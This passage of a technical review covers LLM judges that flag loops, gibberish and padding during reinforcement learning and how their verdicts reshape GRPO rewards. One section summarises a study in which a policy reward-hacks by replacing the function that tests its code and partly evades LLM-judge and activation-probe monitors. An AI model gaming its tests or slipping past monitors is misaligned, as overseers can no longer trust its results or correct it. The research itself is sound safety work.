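To check these deletions, Hu and colleagues compared the removed background passages with the accepted human answers. For the two models they report, 97.4% and 98.7% of the passages contained information that the human answer's background material also left out. These high rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost any deletion will pass the test if the human answer contains little background.

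### Re-checking in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, needs a different standard because repetition there can be useful. For example, recalculating a total of 46.80 euros may reveal a discount that the policy missed the first time. Even if the second calculation gives the same result and adds nothing to the answer, it is still a sensible check.

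Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only the text that the user sees. If a model returns its reasoning separately, their judge never receives it. Using the same prompt on a whole rollout would produce many false alarms, because the prompt treats phrases such as "let me check" as leaked reasoning, and such phrases are normal in a reasoning trace. The trace therefore needs its own prompt, or at least its own exemptions. Paul and colleagues' prompt for loops, for example, exempts ordinary verification.

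A useful criterion is whether the repeated step could have changed the result. Adding 46.80 and 13.20 to confirm that they make 60 is a real check, because it would expose a mistake in the subtraction. Writing "So the total is 46.80 euros, as calculated" cannot reveal a mistake. Repeating a calculation the same way is a weaker check, because it may catch a slip but a wrong method will produce the same wrong answer again.

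### Why a reward that ignores length favours overthinking

Overthinking means a model keeps reasoning when further work has little or no value. If the reward depends only on correctness, overthinking can be the best strategy.

Let n be the number of times the policy checks its answer, N the largest number that fits into its token budget, and p(n) the probability that the final answer is correct after n checks. The argument needs three assumptions:

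1. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the length.
2. Another check never makes a correct final answer less likely, so p(n + 1) ≥ p(n).
3. The policy can complete all N checks and still give its answer.

The expected reward after n checks is 1 × p(n) + 0 × (1 − p(n)) = p(n). Since p never falls, no number of checks gives a higher expected reward than N. If every check raises p, N is the only optimum.

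Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time, and each check corrects half of the remaining errors. Then

p(n) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ.

Accuracy rises to 90% after one check, 95% after two and 97.5% after three. The tenth check adds only about 0.02 percentage points, but it still increases the expected reward if the reward ignores length. If each check lowered the reward by 0.01, the best policy would stop after four, because the fourth adds 0.0125 and the fifth only 0.00625.

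The second assumption is the weakest, because a model can also talk itself out of a correct answer. Let c be the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer and b the chance that it spoils a right one. After one check, accuracy changes from p to

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c.

Checking improves the result only if (1 − p)c is greater than pb. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.5, b must be below 0.125. Above that, stopping at once earns a higher expected reward, even if the reward ignores length.

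The argument also applies to the best policy, which training may never reach. In GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so the update favours neither long traces nor short ones. A gain of 0.02 percentage points is far too small to show up in a few groups. The reward does not train the policy to remove checks that no longer help.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using only correctness as the reward, and tested them without a separate reasoning phase. For the four-billion-parameter model, the share of repetitive answers rose from 33.0% to 43.8%, while accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. For the eight-billion-parameter model, repetition rose from 25.3% to 36.3% and accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The models may have learned to reason at greater length inside their answers, with some of the added text helping and some only repeating,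 so the experiment does not show that the extra repetition caused the gain in accuracy.

### Penalizing overlap and continuation

A flat per-token penalty applies equally to useful and useless reasoning. A dual-redundancy penalty instead depends on how much the steps overlap before the first correct answer and how long the trace continues after it.

Split the trace into steps s₁ to s_T, and let s_k be the first step that contains the correct answer. For k ≥ 2, one simple version of the penalty uses

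overlap: O = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ max similarity(sᵢ, sⱼ), where i runs from 2 to k and the maximum is over all earlier steps j < i

continuation: E = (tokens after s_k) / (all tokens in the trace)

reward = correct × (1 − αO − βE).

If k is 1, O is 0. "Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It could come from sentence embeddings or from a pairwise judge like the one Fan and colleagues use, with the judge's scores converted so that 4 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1.

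For example, a trace might have five steps of 100 tokens each, with the correct answer first appearing in step 3. If step 2 has a similarity of 0.2 to step 1, and step 3's highest similarity to an earlier step is 0.4, O is 0.3. Two of the five steps come after the correct answer, so E is 0.4. With α and β both at 0.2, a correct final answer earns 1 − 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.86.

The scorer needs the reference answer or a reliable scoring judge to find s_k. A degeneration judge given only the question and the trace could estimate O but could not determine where the first correct answer is. It could look for the first complete answer instead, but that answer might be wrong.

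The continuation term has a more serious problem, which is that it relies on hindsight. The policy doesn't know whether its first answer is correct when it decides whether to check it. In the example above, the first answer is right 80% of the time and one check corrects half of the errors. Suppose that a check after a correct answer costs d in reward. The check then leads to an expected reward of

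0.8(1 − d) + 0.1.

The 0.1 comes from the answers that the check corrects, which incur no continuation penalty because the first correct answer appears in the check. Without the check, the expected reward is 0.8, so the check raises the expected reward only if d is below 0.125. A stronger penalty would teach the policy to skip a check that raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

The overlap term can also penalize useful work, such as a brute-force search that reuses one template. An LLM judge with a progress criterion like Paul and colleagues' should handle this better than embeddings. The continuation term is therefore easier to compute if a reference answer is available, while the overlap term depends more on the judge.

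### Traces that are hard to read but useful

The policy uses its trace as input for later tokens, so a few symbols or an abbreviated note may be enough to keep an intermediate result available, even if a reader can't understand them. The terse notes in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's study are a mild example.

Readable answers aren't necessarily useful either. In the study by Hu and colleagues, engineers preferred the model's answer for readability on 58.3% of questions and the human answer on 35.1%, although they found most of the model's answers redundant. These were final answers, but fluent padding can make a trace look better in the same way. Wang and colleagues also caution that a written rationale may not reveal the process that produced an answer. A judge therefore can't conclude from a clear explanation that the model relied on it.

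A more direct test is to delete a step, let the policy continue from that point many times, and compare its accuracy with and without the step:

value of a step = P(correct answer with the step) − P(correct answer without it).

Measuring how deleting a step affects accuracy takes many samples. If the deletion lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, about 100 continuations of each version are needed before the difference is twice its standard error. That takes too much compute to do for every rollout, but a developer could use the test to audit a judge. If deleting steps that the judge called redundant or meaningless lowers accuracy, those flags were false alarms. The test can miss a useful step, because the policy may write it again when it continues.

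A developer may still want readable traces, for example so that people can notice when a model plans to cheat. That is a reason to give "hard to read" its own label. If the judge labels hard-to-read text as redundancy or gibberish, the developer can't tell whether a penalty is removing wasted text or reasoning that the policy needs.

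## How the verdict changes the reward

When a judge flags a rollout, the trainer can replace the reward with a fixed low value, subtract a penalty that grows with the severity of the fault, multiply the reward by a number between 0 and 1, or leave the rollout out of the update. If the fault is rare, the developer can also train on prompts that provoke it, so that there are more faulty rollouts to penalize. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so these choices also affect what the policy learns from rollouts without the fault.

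### One group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem. Three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and four are wrong but readable and earn 0. The eighth is gibberish, but the scoring judge accepts it, so it also earns 1. A degeneration judge then flags it.

| Treatment of the gibberish | Its reward | Its advantage | Each correct answer | Each wrong readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
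| No filter | 1 | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Replace the reward with 0, or multiply it by 0 | 0 | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| Replace the reward with −1 | −1 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 |
| Subtract 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.30 | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| Subtract 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.40 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| Drop it before calculating advantages | None | No update | +1.07 | −0.80 |
| Drop it after calculating advantages | 1 | No update | +0.94 | −0.94 |

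A reward of 0 treats the gibberish like any other wrong answer. A reward of −1, which Hou and colleagues used for loops and garbled text, penalizes it more than twice as hard. But it also lowers the group's mean and widens the spread, so the advantage of an ordinary wrong answer goes from −0.72 to −0.35, about half the penalty. If the other seven answers were all wrong, a reward of −1 for the gibberish would give each of them an advantage of +0.35, and training would reinforce them just for being readable.

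Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues also used a modified GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Under that rule, changing the reward for gibberish from 0 to −1 shrinks a wrong answer's negative advantage by a third instead of half, from −0.375 to −0.25. A correct answer's advantage rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

A subtracted penalty gives the gibberish a negative advantage only if it brings the reward below the average of the other seven, which is 3/7, so the penalty must exceed 0.57. With a penalty of 0.4, training still reinforces the gibberish, but more weakly. With a penalty of 0.8, training discourages the gibberish, but only half as strongly as it discourages a readable wrong answer, so a policy that can't solve the problem would do better by writing gibberish that the scoring judge accepts.

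Multiplying the reward by 0 has the same effect as replacing it with 0, but a multiplier is unsafe if rewards can be negative, because it would raise a reward of −0.36 to 0. *POLARIS*, the story-writing study, avoids this problem by multiplying only the judge's score and subtracting its repetition penalty separately.

If the trainer drops the gibberish before calculating the mean reward, the gibberish has no influence on the other answers. If the trainer drops it afterwards, the undeserved reward of 1 stays in the mean, and the other answers get the same advantages as with no filter. The trainer can also keep the gibberish in the mean with a reward of 0 but leave it out of the update, much as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does with unfinished rollouts. The correct answers then get an advantage of +1.21 and the wrong ones −0.72. This third option might suit long loops with large gradients, such as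 those in *MiniMax-M1*.

If the judge mistakenly flags a correct answer because of a repetitive table, a reward of −1 still gives every token of that answer an advantage of −1.77. Dropping the answer only removes one good example from training, so the judge needs to be more accurate when flagged answers are treated more harshly.

### A graded penalty for a forecasting model

Turtel and colleagues subtract a graded penalty from their forecasting reward, which had ignored gibberish and mixed languages. When they scaled training from 10,000 questions to more than 100,000, they added a scorer that checks each response for three faults:

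- passages in a language other than English that are out of context
- nonsense or random strings of characters
- no explanation of the final answer in the reasoning block

The scorer fills in a structured form with fields such as "contains_non_english", "contains_gibberish" and "explanation_quality". Turtel and colleagues call these fields Boolean but also give them a range from 0 to 1, and the penalties use proportions, so the scorer presumably estimates how much of the text is faulty. If p is the forecast and y the outcome, the reward is roughly

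R = −(p − y)² − λ_lang × (non-English share) − λ_gib × (gibberish share) − λ_miss × (1 if there is no explanation) + λ_exp × (explanation quality).

The last term applies only if the response contains an explanation. None of the added terms depends directly on p, so for a given text, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest probability.

Turtel and colleagues don't give values for the four weights, although the filter's effect depends on them. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 and a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09. If λ_lang were 0.1, an answer that was half Chinese would lose 0.05, so a half-Chinese answer with a forecast of 0.8 would earn the same as an English answer with a forecast of 0.7.

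The scoring routine cuts off any input beyond 16,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens of English. This keeps the evaluation stable, but it hides any later gibberish and could remove the final answer from a long response. The scorer could not then check whether the reasoning explained the answer. This may have been rare, because the training set-up also limited the length of responses.

An invalid form may cause a more serious problem. Any formatting error or missing field sets the reward to zero. The forecast part of the reward runs from −1 to 0, so zero is the reward for a perfect forecast, whereas it would be a harsh penalty if rewards ran from 0 to 1. Suppose three responses forecast 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for an event that happens, and a fourth causes an invalid form. Leaving aside the other terms, the rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and 0, so the fourth response has the highest advantage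 in the group.

Turtel and colleagues may have shifted the rewards before this step, but they don't mention it. If the zero applies only to the scorer's part of the reward, an invalid form cancels only the penalties, but that would still favour a response that disrupts the scorer. Adding 1 to every forecast reward would fix this by making zero the worst result. A response with no readable probability already gets the worst forecast reward, −1.

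With the safeguards in place, gibberish became less common, but some ungrammatical phrases and gaps remained, such as "Looking a...ould impact the price." Turtel and colleagues don't report how often either happened. They added the filter together with length limits, early stopping and about ten times as much training data, and ran no comparison in which only the filter changed. The experiment therefore shows that a filter like this can be part of a stable training run, but not how much it contributes to that stability. Turtel and colleagues also don't name the model behind the scorer, so other researchers can't test how well it recognises gibberish.

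A penalty for mixing languages can also push a policy towards the wrong language. Xiaomi (2025) describes such a penalty for Chinese and English in its MiMo-7B technical report. Chinese characters in an English answer are easy to find, but English words in a Chinese answer may belong to a formula or a program. The penalty did not fully stop the mixing and created a risk that the policy would answer every question in English. A judge that sees the question could reduce this risk by checking whether the answer is in the language the user expects.

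### One call for quality and degeneration

A scoring judge can also check for broken text, so that each rollout needs only one call. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, deliberately trained a model to give dangerous advice. They wanted to find out whether an earlier stage of training could confine such behaviour to a specially marked context. Their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, returned either a danger score from 0 to 4 or one of five categories:

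| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incoherent | −1 |
| Off topic | −1 |
| Refusal | −1 |
| Hedged | 0 |
| Inaccurate | +0.5 |

A response flagged as repetitive, gibberish or irrelevant gets no danger score, and the verdict replaces its reward with −1. The trainer then adds a length penalty, which is 0 up to 768 tokens and falls to −1 at the limit of 1,024. A short string of gibberish therefore gets −1 in total, and a loop that runs to the limit gets −2.

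The categories for off-topic and inaccurate responses exist because models rewarded for irrelevant or made-up advice rambled. The prompt defines a confident answer to a different question as off topic, so a sentence about the Eiffel Tower would receive −1 if the question was about ticket prices.

Because three categories earn the same reward, training doesn't favor any of them over the others. In a group with seven refusals and one gibberish response of similar length, every advantage is zero. That was acceptable in this experiment, which aimed to eliminate refusals, but an ordinary assistant should learn that an honest refusal is better than gibberish. Since the categories are already separate, a developer could easily give refusals a reward of 0 and gibberish −1.

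*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about the care of hospital patients. A judge marks each criterion in a rubric as true or false. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the rubric reward is the sum of the points for the true criteria divided by the sum of all positive points, limited to between 0 and 1. If the answer "has repeating text or is nonsensical", the judge must mark every criterion false, even those that parts of the answer meet, so the rubric reward is 0.

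This rule needs no extra call, but it has three weaknesses. First, a readable answer with enough negative points also gets 0, so the rubric doesn't distinguish a loop from dangerous advice. Second, "repeating text" is a broad description, so an answer that sensibly repeats a patient's test result could be flagged by mistake and lose its whole rubric reward. Third, the zero applies only to the rubric, so a flagged answer can still earn up to 1 point for the format and up to 1 for correct tags around the reasoning.

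In the version for Qwen3-8B, a looping answer with correct tags can therefore earn 2 points out of 3. A good answer with a rubric reward of 0.8 earns 2.8 if its tags are correct. But if the policy omits the closing tag, the good answer loses the format point and most of the tag reward. It then earns 1.2, less than the loop. Multiplying the total by the verdict would fix this, since none of these rewards is negative. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nagar and colleagues also subtract the share of repeated 3-grams to stabilise early training.

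### A quality score with a steep lower end

When a judge returns a score from 0 to 100, the developer must decide how much each point changes the reward. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to simplify texts for language learners. A larger model compared each simplified text with the original and scored its coherence. They prompted this judge to penalize repetitive templates and unnatural sentences heavily, because a policy might use them to gain reward.

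With the score c rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main part of the coherence reward is

max(1 − ((1 − c)/0.4)², 0).

| Judge's score | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence reward | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

A drop in score from 100 to 90 lowers the reward by 0.06, while a drop from 70 to 60 lowers it by 0.44. Small disagreements about good texts, which may be noise, therefore have little effect on the reward. The reward reaches 0 at a score of 60, the top of the range that the prompt describes as machine-generated, and stays there for all lower scores. A stiff but readable text with a score of 55 gets the same reward as gibberish with a score of 5, so if every text in the group scores below 60, this term can't help the policy improve.

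Jeong and colleagues also subtract up to 0.05 for keeping difficult words from the original text, because a policy could otherwise earn a high coherence score by copying it. The total reward is a weighted sum of coherence, preserved meaning and the share of easy vocabulary. Output that repeats easy words would score well on vocabulary but badly on coherence and meaning, so it should earn a lower reward than a proper simplification unless the vocabulary weight is very high.

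After training, the share of suitable vocabulary in the English texts rose from 72.6% to 81.6%, while coherence fell from 86.9 to 82.9 out of 100, as scored by two models that had not supplied the training reward. Some loss is to be expected, since a text that stays close to the original is easier to keep coherent. But the drop also shows that when coherence is only one term in a weighted sum, the policy can lose some coherence and still earn a higher total reward by gaining more on the other terms.

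### Penalizing answers that resemble each other

Each answer can be free of repetition while the policy writes nearly the same answer every time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, encountered this problem when they trained a model for emotional support conversations. Late in training, its replies became increasingly repetitive. They used sentence embeddings instead of a judge to measure the similarity and adjusted each reward r as follows:

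new reward = r / ((1 + τh)(1 + τg)).

Here h is the reply's average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation, and g is its average similarity to the other replies in the group. The factor τ rises with the average length of the replies in the group. It is about 0.18 for two words, 0.5 for five and 0.99 for fifteen, so a "hello" loses little reward for resembling other greetings.

Suppose three of four replies are nearly identical and earn 3 points each, while the fourth is different and earns 2.5. Each of the three has a group similarity of 0.8, the fourth has 0.4, and all four have a similarity of 0.3 to the conversation. With τ close to 1, each of the similar replies gets 3/(1.3 × 1.8) = 1.28, and the different one gets 2.5/(1.3 × 1.4) = 1.37. Training therefore favours the reply that the reward model scored lower. This may be acceptable for the sake of variety, but it would be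 a poor rule for maths, where correct answers ought to resemble each other.

The method also stops working once the policy has collapsed completely. If all four replies are equally similar, the formula divides every reward by the same number, and standard GRPO then cancels that number when it divides by the standard deviation. Gibberish keeps most of its reward because it resembles neither the other replies nor the conversation. *PEER* gives zero reward to output that doesn't follow the required format, but gibberish in the right format would need a separate check.

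On an emotional-support benchmark, the adjustment raised the diversity score from 67.9 to 78.5 and the average over six qualities from 86.6 to 88.9. The safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6. *PEER* doesn't establish why, but a reward for being different could plausibly discourage standard safe advice, such as telling someone in crisis to seek professional help.

### Training on prompts that provoke the fault

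All these methods need faulty rollouts, which can be rare. According to the technical report on GLM-4.5 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, faults such as mixed languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes often occur in less than 1% of outputs. Penalizing them during general training worked but was inefficient, because so few samples contained a fault. The developers therefore collected prompts that were likely to trigger the faults and trained the model on them in a separate stage with penalties, which reduced the remaining errors.

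Selecting prompts that often trigger the fault lets the penalty affect training in more groups. If 1% of outputs are faulty, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a faulty rollout (1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077), and the penalty has no effect on training in the other groups. If the selected prompts trigger the fault 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain at least one faulty rollout. Most of these groups also contain sound rollouts, so training can compare the two directly.

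The extra stage still needs one of the other treatments to penalize the faults, and it works only for faults that are already known. It could also teach the policy to avoid a fault on the selected prompts without changing its behaviour elsewhere, so developers should also measure the fault on ordinary prompts. False alarms matter more if most of the selected prompts ask for tables or code, because the judge will often process text that looks like a loop but isn't one.

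### Penalizing a rollout or dropping it

The best comparison of penalizing flagged rollouts with dropping them comes from a study of a different fault, reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by replacing the function that tested its code. They monitored the rollouts with either an LLM judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They then gave flagged rollouts a fixed penalty, gave them a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, or dropped them from training. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

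Light penalties failed, and the policy learned the trick despite them. The expected rewards help explain this. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a successful trick earned 3.5. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3. The expected rewards are then

trick: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

where 0.35 is the share of honest attempts that succeed. Wong and colleagues report the same two values. With half the penalty, the trick would earn 2.15 and an honest attempt 1.40, so the policy would do better by cheating.

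The same reasoning gives a minimum penalty for gibberish. Let a be the rate at which the scoring judge accepts the gibberish, q the policy's success rate when it tries to solve the problem, c the share of gibberish that the degeneration judge catches, and f its rate of false alarms. A subtracted penalty λ makes gibberish the worse choice only if

a − cλ < q − fλ, which means λ > (a − q)/(c − f), provided that c is larger than f.

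With a = 0.9, c = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the penalty has to exceed 0.90 on hard problems, where q is 0.2. On easy problems, where q is 0.7, a penalty of 0.26 is enough. A fixed penalty that works on easy problems may therefore be too weak on hard ones.

Very strong penalties caused a different problem. With a proportional penalty at twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated, which Wong and colleagues define as accuracy falling below half its starting level. The text in these runs may still have been readable. The penalty made up so much of the reward that the policy gave only incorrect answers as it learned to satisfy the monitor.

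Dropping flagged rollouts worked better with probes than with judges, where it had no advantage over a penalty. With probes, it kept the policy from learning to shift its activations away from what the probe detected, although the policy still found tricks that the probe missed.

A likely weakness of dropping flagged rollouts is that the policy gets no negative signal from them, while the bad rollouts that the judge misses still enter the update with the full reward. If the judge catches 80% of the accepted gibberish, training still reinforces gibberish, though only one-fifth as often. Penalizing flagged rollouts instead can make the average signal negative. The over-long rollouts in *rStar2-Agent* also suggest that dropping has this weakness.

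How far the comparison applies to broken text depends on the fault. The calculation of expected rewards holds for any fault that earns reward. The results for specific monitors may not transfer, because replacing a test function requires working code, so the judge had to recognise a trick in readable text. Random characters are easier to recognise, and a judge may catch enough of them for even a moderate penalty to work. Padding is closer to the programming case, since the policy can vary it while keeping it readable. The evidence also comes from one small model that answered without a reasoning trace. A penalty still seems the better default for gibberish that a scoring judge accepts, while dropping suits text that earns no reward but causes large gradients.

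### What the verdicts cost

O'Brien and colleagues generated 64 rollouts per step for 2,000 steps, so a run needed 128,000 judge calls. On the programming task, Wong and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per step for 400 steps. Each setting they repeated with ten seeds therefore required about a million rollouts.

Input tokens usually account for most of the judge's cost. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the average rollout takes another 1,000, and the judge costs 40 cents per million input tokens. Then 128,000 calls cost about $100. With rollouts of 16,000 tokens, the same calls cost about $870. Returning only a label adds little to this, but generating reasoning adds more output tokens, which typically cost several times as much as input tokens.

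One slow verdict can also hold up a whole group of rollouts, because the trainer can't calculate the group's advantages until it has all the rewards. Running the judge on the developer's own hardware avoids delays at an outside provider but takes up processors that could generate rollouts.

Combining the two roles in one call doesn't always save much computation. In *CLR-voyance*, the scoring judge also reads the patient's history, and the prompts can be up to 65,536 tokens long, while an answer has at most 4,096. A degeneration judge doesn't need the history, so at those maximum lengths, a second call with just the question and the answer would add about 6% to the text that the judges read. The developer would then have a separate label for broken text and could apply it to the whole reward.

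How the verdict changes the reward also determines how many judge calls the trainer needs. If a flag only sets the reward to 0, the judge can skip every rollout that already has a reward of 0. In the group of eight, it would read four answers instead of eight. On hard problems, where the vulnerable scoring judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, it would skip about 80% of them. If flagged rollouts instead get −1 or are dropped from the update, the judge also has to check the answers with a reward of 0 for broken text.

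## What these judges catch and miss

No published study appears to report how often degeneration judges miss loops, gibberish or irrelevant text in training rollouts, or how often they flag sound rollouts. The rate at which a scoring judge accepts gibberish doesn't measure these errors. Measuring them requires rollouts that people have labelled as broken or sound, and very few researchers have obtained such labels. The three judges that Gong and colleagues used flagged similar shares of outputs, but that doesn't show that the judges were accurate.

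Fan et al. and Zeng et al. each compared a judge's redundancy scores with human ratings. For the other faults, the closest evidence comes from studies of poor summaries and low-quality prose, which are harder to recognise than text stuck in a loop.

### Finding the few bad summaries

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with human raters on machine-written summaries of news articles. Three developers of summarization systems and four crowdworkers (paid online raters) had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The study used the developers' scores as the reference and counted 3 or below as unacceptable. Each model received the article, the summary and the definition of one quality, and wrote a short analysis before scoring the summary.

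The table shows how well GPT-4 and the crowdworkers found unacceptable summaries. Precision is the share of their flags that were correct, and recall is the share of unacceptable summaries they caught.

| Quality | Unacceptable summaries | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Crowd precision | Crowd recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 65% | 71% | 8% | 17% |
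| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% | 9% | 30% |
| Relevance, including redundancy | 21.1% | 44% | 69% | 24% | 17% |

Fluency, which covers ungrammatical sentences and formatting problems, is the closest of the four to gibberish. GPT-4 missed more than half of the summaries with poor fluency, and almost half of its flags were wrong. The crowdworkers' flags were right only a little more often than random flags, which would have been right 7.1% of the time.

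High overall accuracy doesn't show that a judge can find bad text when most of the text is good. GPT-4's fluency verdicts matched the developers' about 93% of the time, but 93% of the summaries were fluent, so a judge that passed every summary would have done equally well. GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about 3% of the fluent summaries, but there were so many of them that its false alarms were almost as numerous as its correct flags.

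Mistakes in the reference labels also matter more when faults are rare. Li and colleagues found summaries with spelling errors that the models had flagged but the developers had marked as acceptable, so some of GPT-4's apparent false alarms may be correct.

The same study also tested panels, which average the scores of several judges. It measured them by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. On unacceptable summaries, a panel of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher than its best member alone, at about three times the cost of one judge. A panel of three weaker models scored lower than its best member on coherence (0.66 against 0.69) and about the same on the other qualities.

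These models are from 2024 or earlier, and a mediocre summary is much harder to recognise than a word repeated 3,000 times, so a current judge should do considerably better on obvious loops and gibberish. The results are probably a better guide to padding and mild incoherence, where a judge has to decide how severe a problem must be to flag it.

### Faults that people disagree about

People also disagree about whether a text has certain faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was "slop", meaning low-quality text of the kind people associate with AI, and then highlighted the faulty passages. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors.

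The models caught 8% to 12% of the texts that the editors had called slop, and 25% to 42% of their flags were right. The editors applied the label to about a third of the texts, so random flags would have been right about as often. But the three editors hardly agreed with each other, so no judge could have matched all of them. Their pairwise kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

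The editors agreed much more on where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. This suggests that developers would get more reliable labels by asking people to mark specific faults in the text than by asking for an overall verdict.

Shaib and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a separate prompt for each type of fault. It then marked at least one passage in 80% of the articles. Its precision in flagging articles was 81%, about what random flagging would achieve, because the editors had marked faults in 82% of them. GPT-5 was poor at finding the faulty passages. About 25% of the text it highlighted for repetition or templates matched the editors' highlights, and only 5% of the text it highlighted for irrelevance did.

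GPT-5 barely improved when its prompt included up to five worked examples, and its precision and recall both stayed at or below 16%. A much smaller Qwen model that Shaib and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task reached 32% precision and 30% recall. If a developer has enough labelled passages, fine-tuning a small judge may be more useful than improving the prompt of a large one.

### Templates that one answer does not reveal

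All the judges so far read one text at a time. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) instead gave GPT-4o batches of answers to find out whether their Llama and Qwen policies had also learned unnatural habits that earned reward. They had trained the policies with a reward model, after using a lie detector to decide which answers in the reward model's training data needed a careful check.

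GPT-4o gave each batch two scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers averaged. The first measured token-level artifacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense. The second measured stylistic regularities, such as a fixed structure or the same opening in many answers. GPT-4o also summarized the patterns it found.

The smallest Llama policy, with one billion parameters, scored 0.25. Its answers often ended with a question such as "Would you like additional information?", but artifacts were rare. The smallest Qwen policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.30. Nearly all its answers opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". A few ended with stray text such as "The rest proceeds as usual." Larger Llama policies scored lower, while the trend for Qwen was less regular.

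A judge that reads only one of these answers has no reason to flag it, because "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a normal way to start bad news. If a policy normally opens 5% of its answers this way and the answers are independent, the chance that at least ten out of 20 do so is about one in 90 million. A batch of 20 can therefore reveal a pattern that no single answer does. However, the prompts in this study invite that opening because they contained awkward facts such as data breaches, so a developer should compare the batch with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts.

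The averaged score is hard to interpret because a batch with strong templates and no artifacts (0.6 and 0) gets the same 0.30 as a readable batch with moderate amounts of both. No human has checked these scores, either. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 50 answers, but they were judging whether the answers were deceptive.

Batch judging is better suited to monitoring than to setting rewards. A batch score doesn't identify which answers to penalize, and subtracting the same amount from every answer in a GRPO group leaves the advantages unchanged. But once the judge has flagged a recurring phrase, a program can count it in every later batch with very little compute.

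### Judges that prefer longer answers

Repetition can also make a judge prefer an answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* with a "repetitive list" test. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

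Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the added list caused the failures.

Length bias in newer judges differs by model family. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

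| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, which may be chance, but the difference between Claude's score and Llama's is too large to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, so the scores might be different if another model had written them.

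As a control, Soumik paired 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o do not simply favour shorter answers. Soumik also tried changing the judging procedure, for example by swapping the order of the answers or asking for step-by-step reasoning, but no change reduced the bias in every model.

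The judges in both studies compared answers for quality, as a scoring judge does. A scoring judge with Llama's bias toward length would reward a policy for padding. The same model might still recognise the padding if asked directly about redundancy, but neither study tested this. Until someone does, it seems safer to choose a degeneration judge from a model family that doesn't favour length.

### Causes of misses and false alarms

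Li and colleagues examined 1,156 cases, mostly ones in which a single model disagreed with the developers and a panel of models did not. Together with the other studies, their analysis supports several causes of misses:

- The judge overlooks part of its instructions. Claude paid little attention to redundant information when it rated relevance, although the definition mentioned redundancy.
- The text is copied from a good source. GPT-4 and Llama often misjudged the coherence of summaries that reproduced sentences from the article. A policy that copies its prompt could cause the same problem.
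- The fault is visible only across answers, like the "Unfortunately" template.
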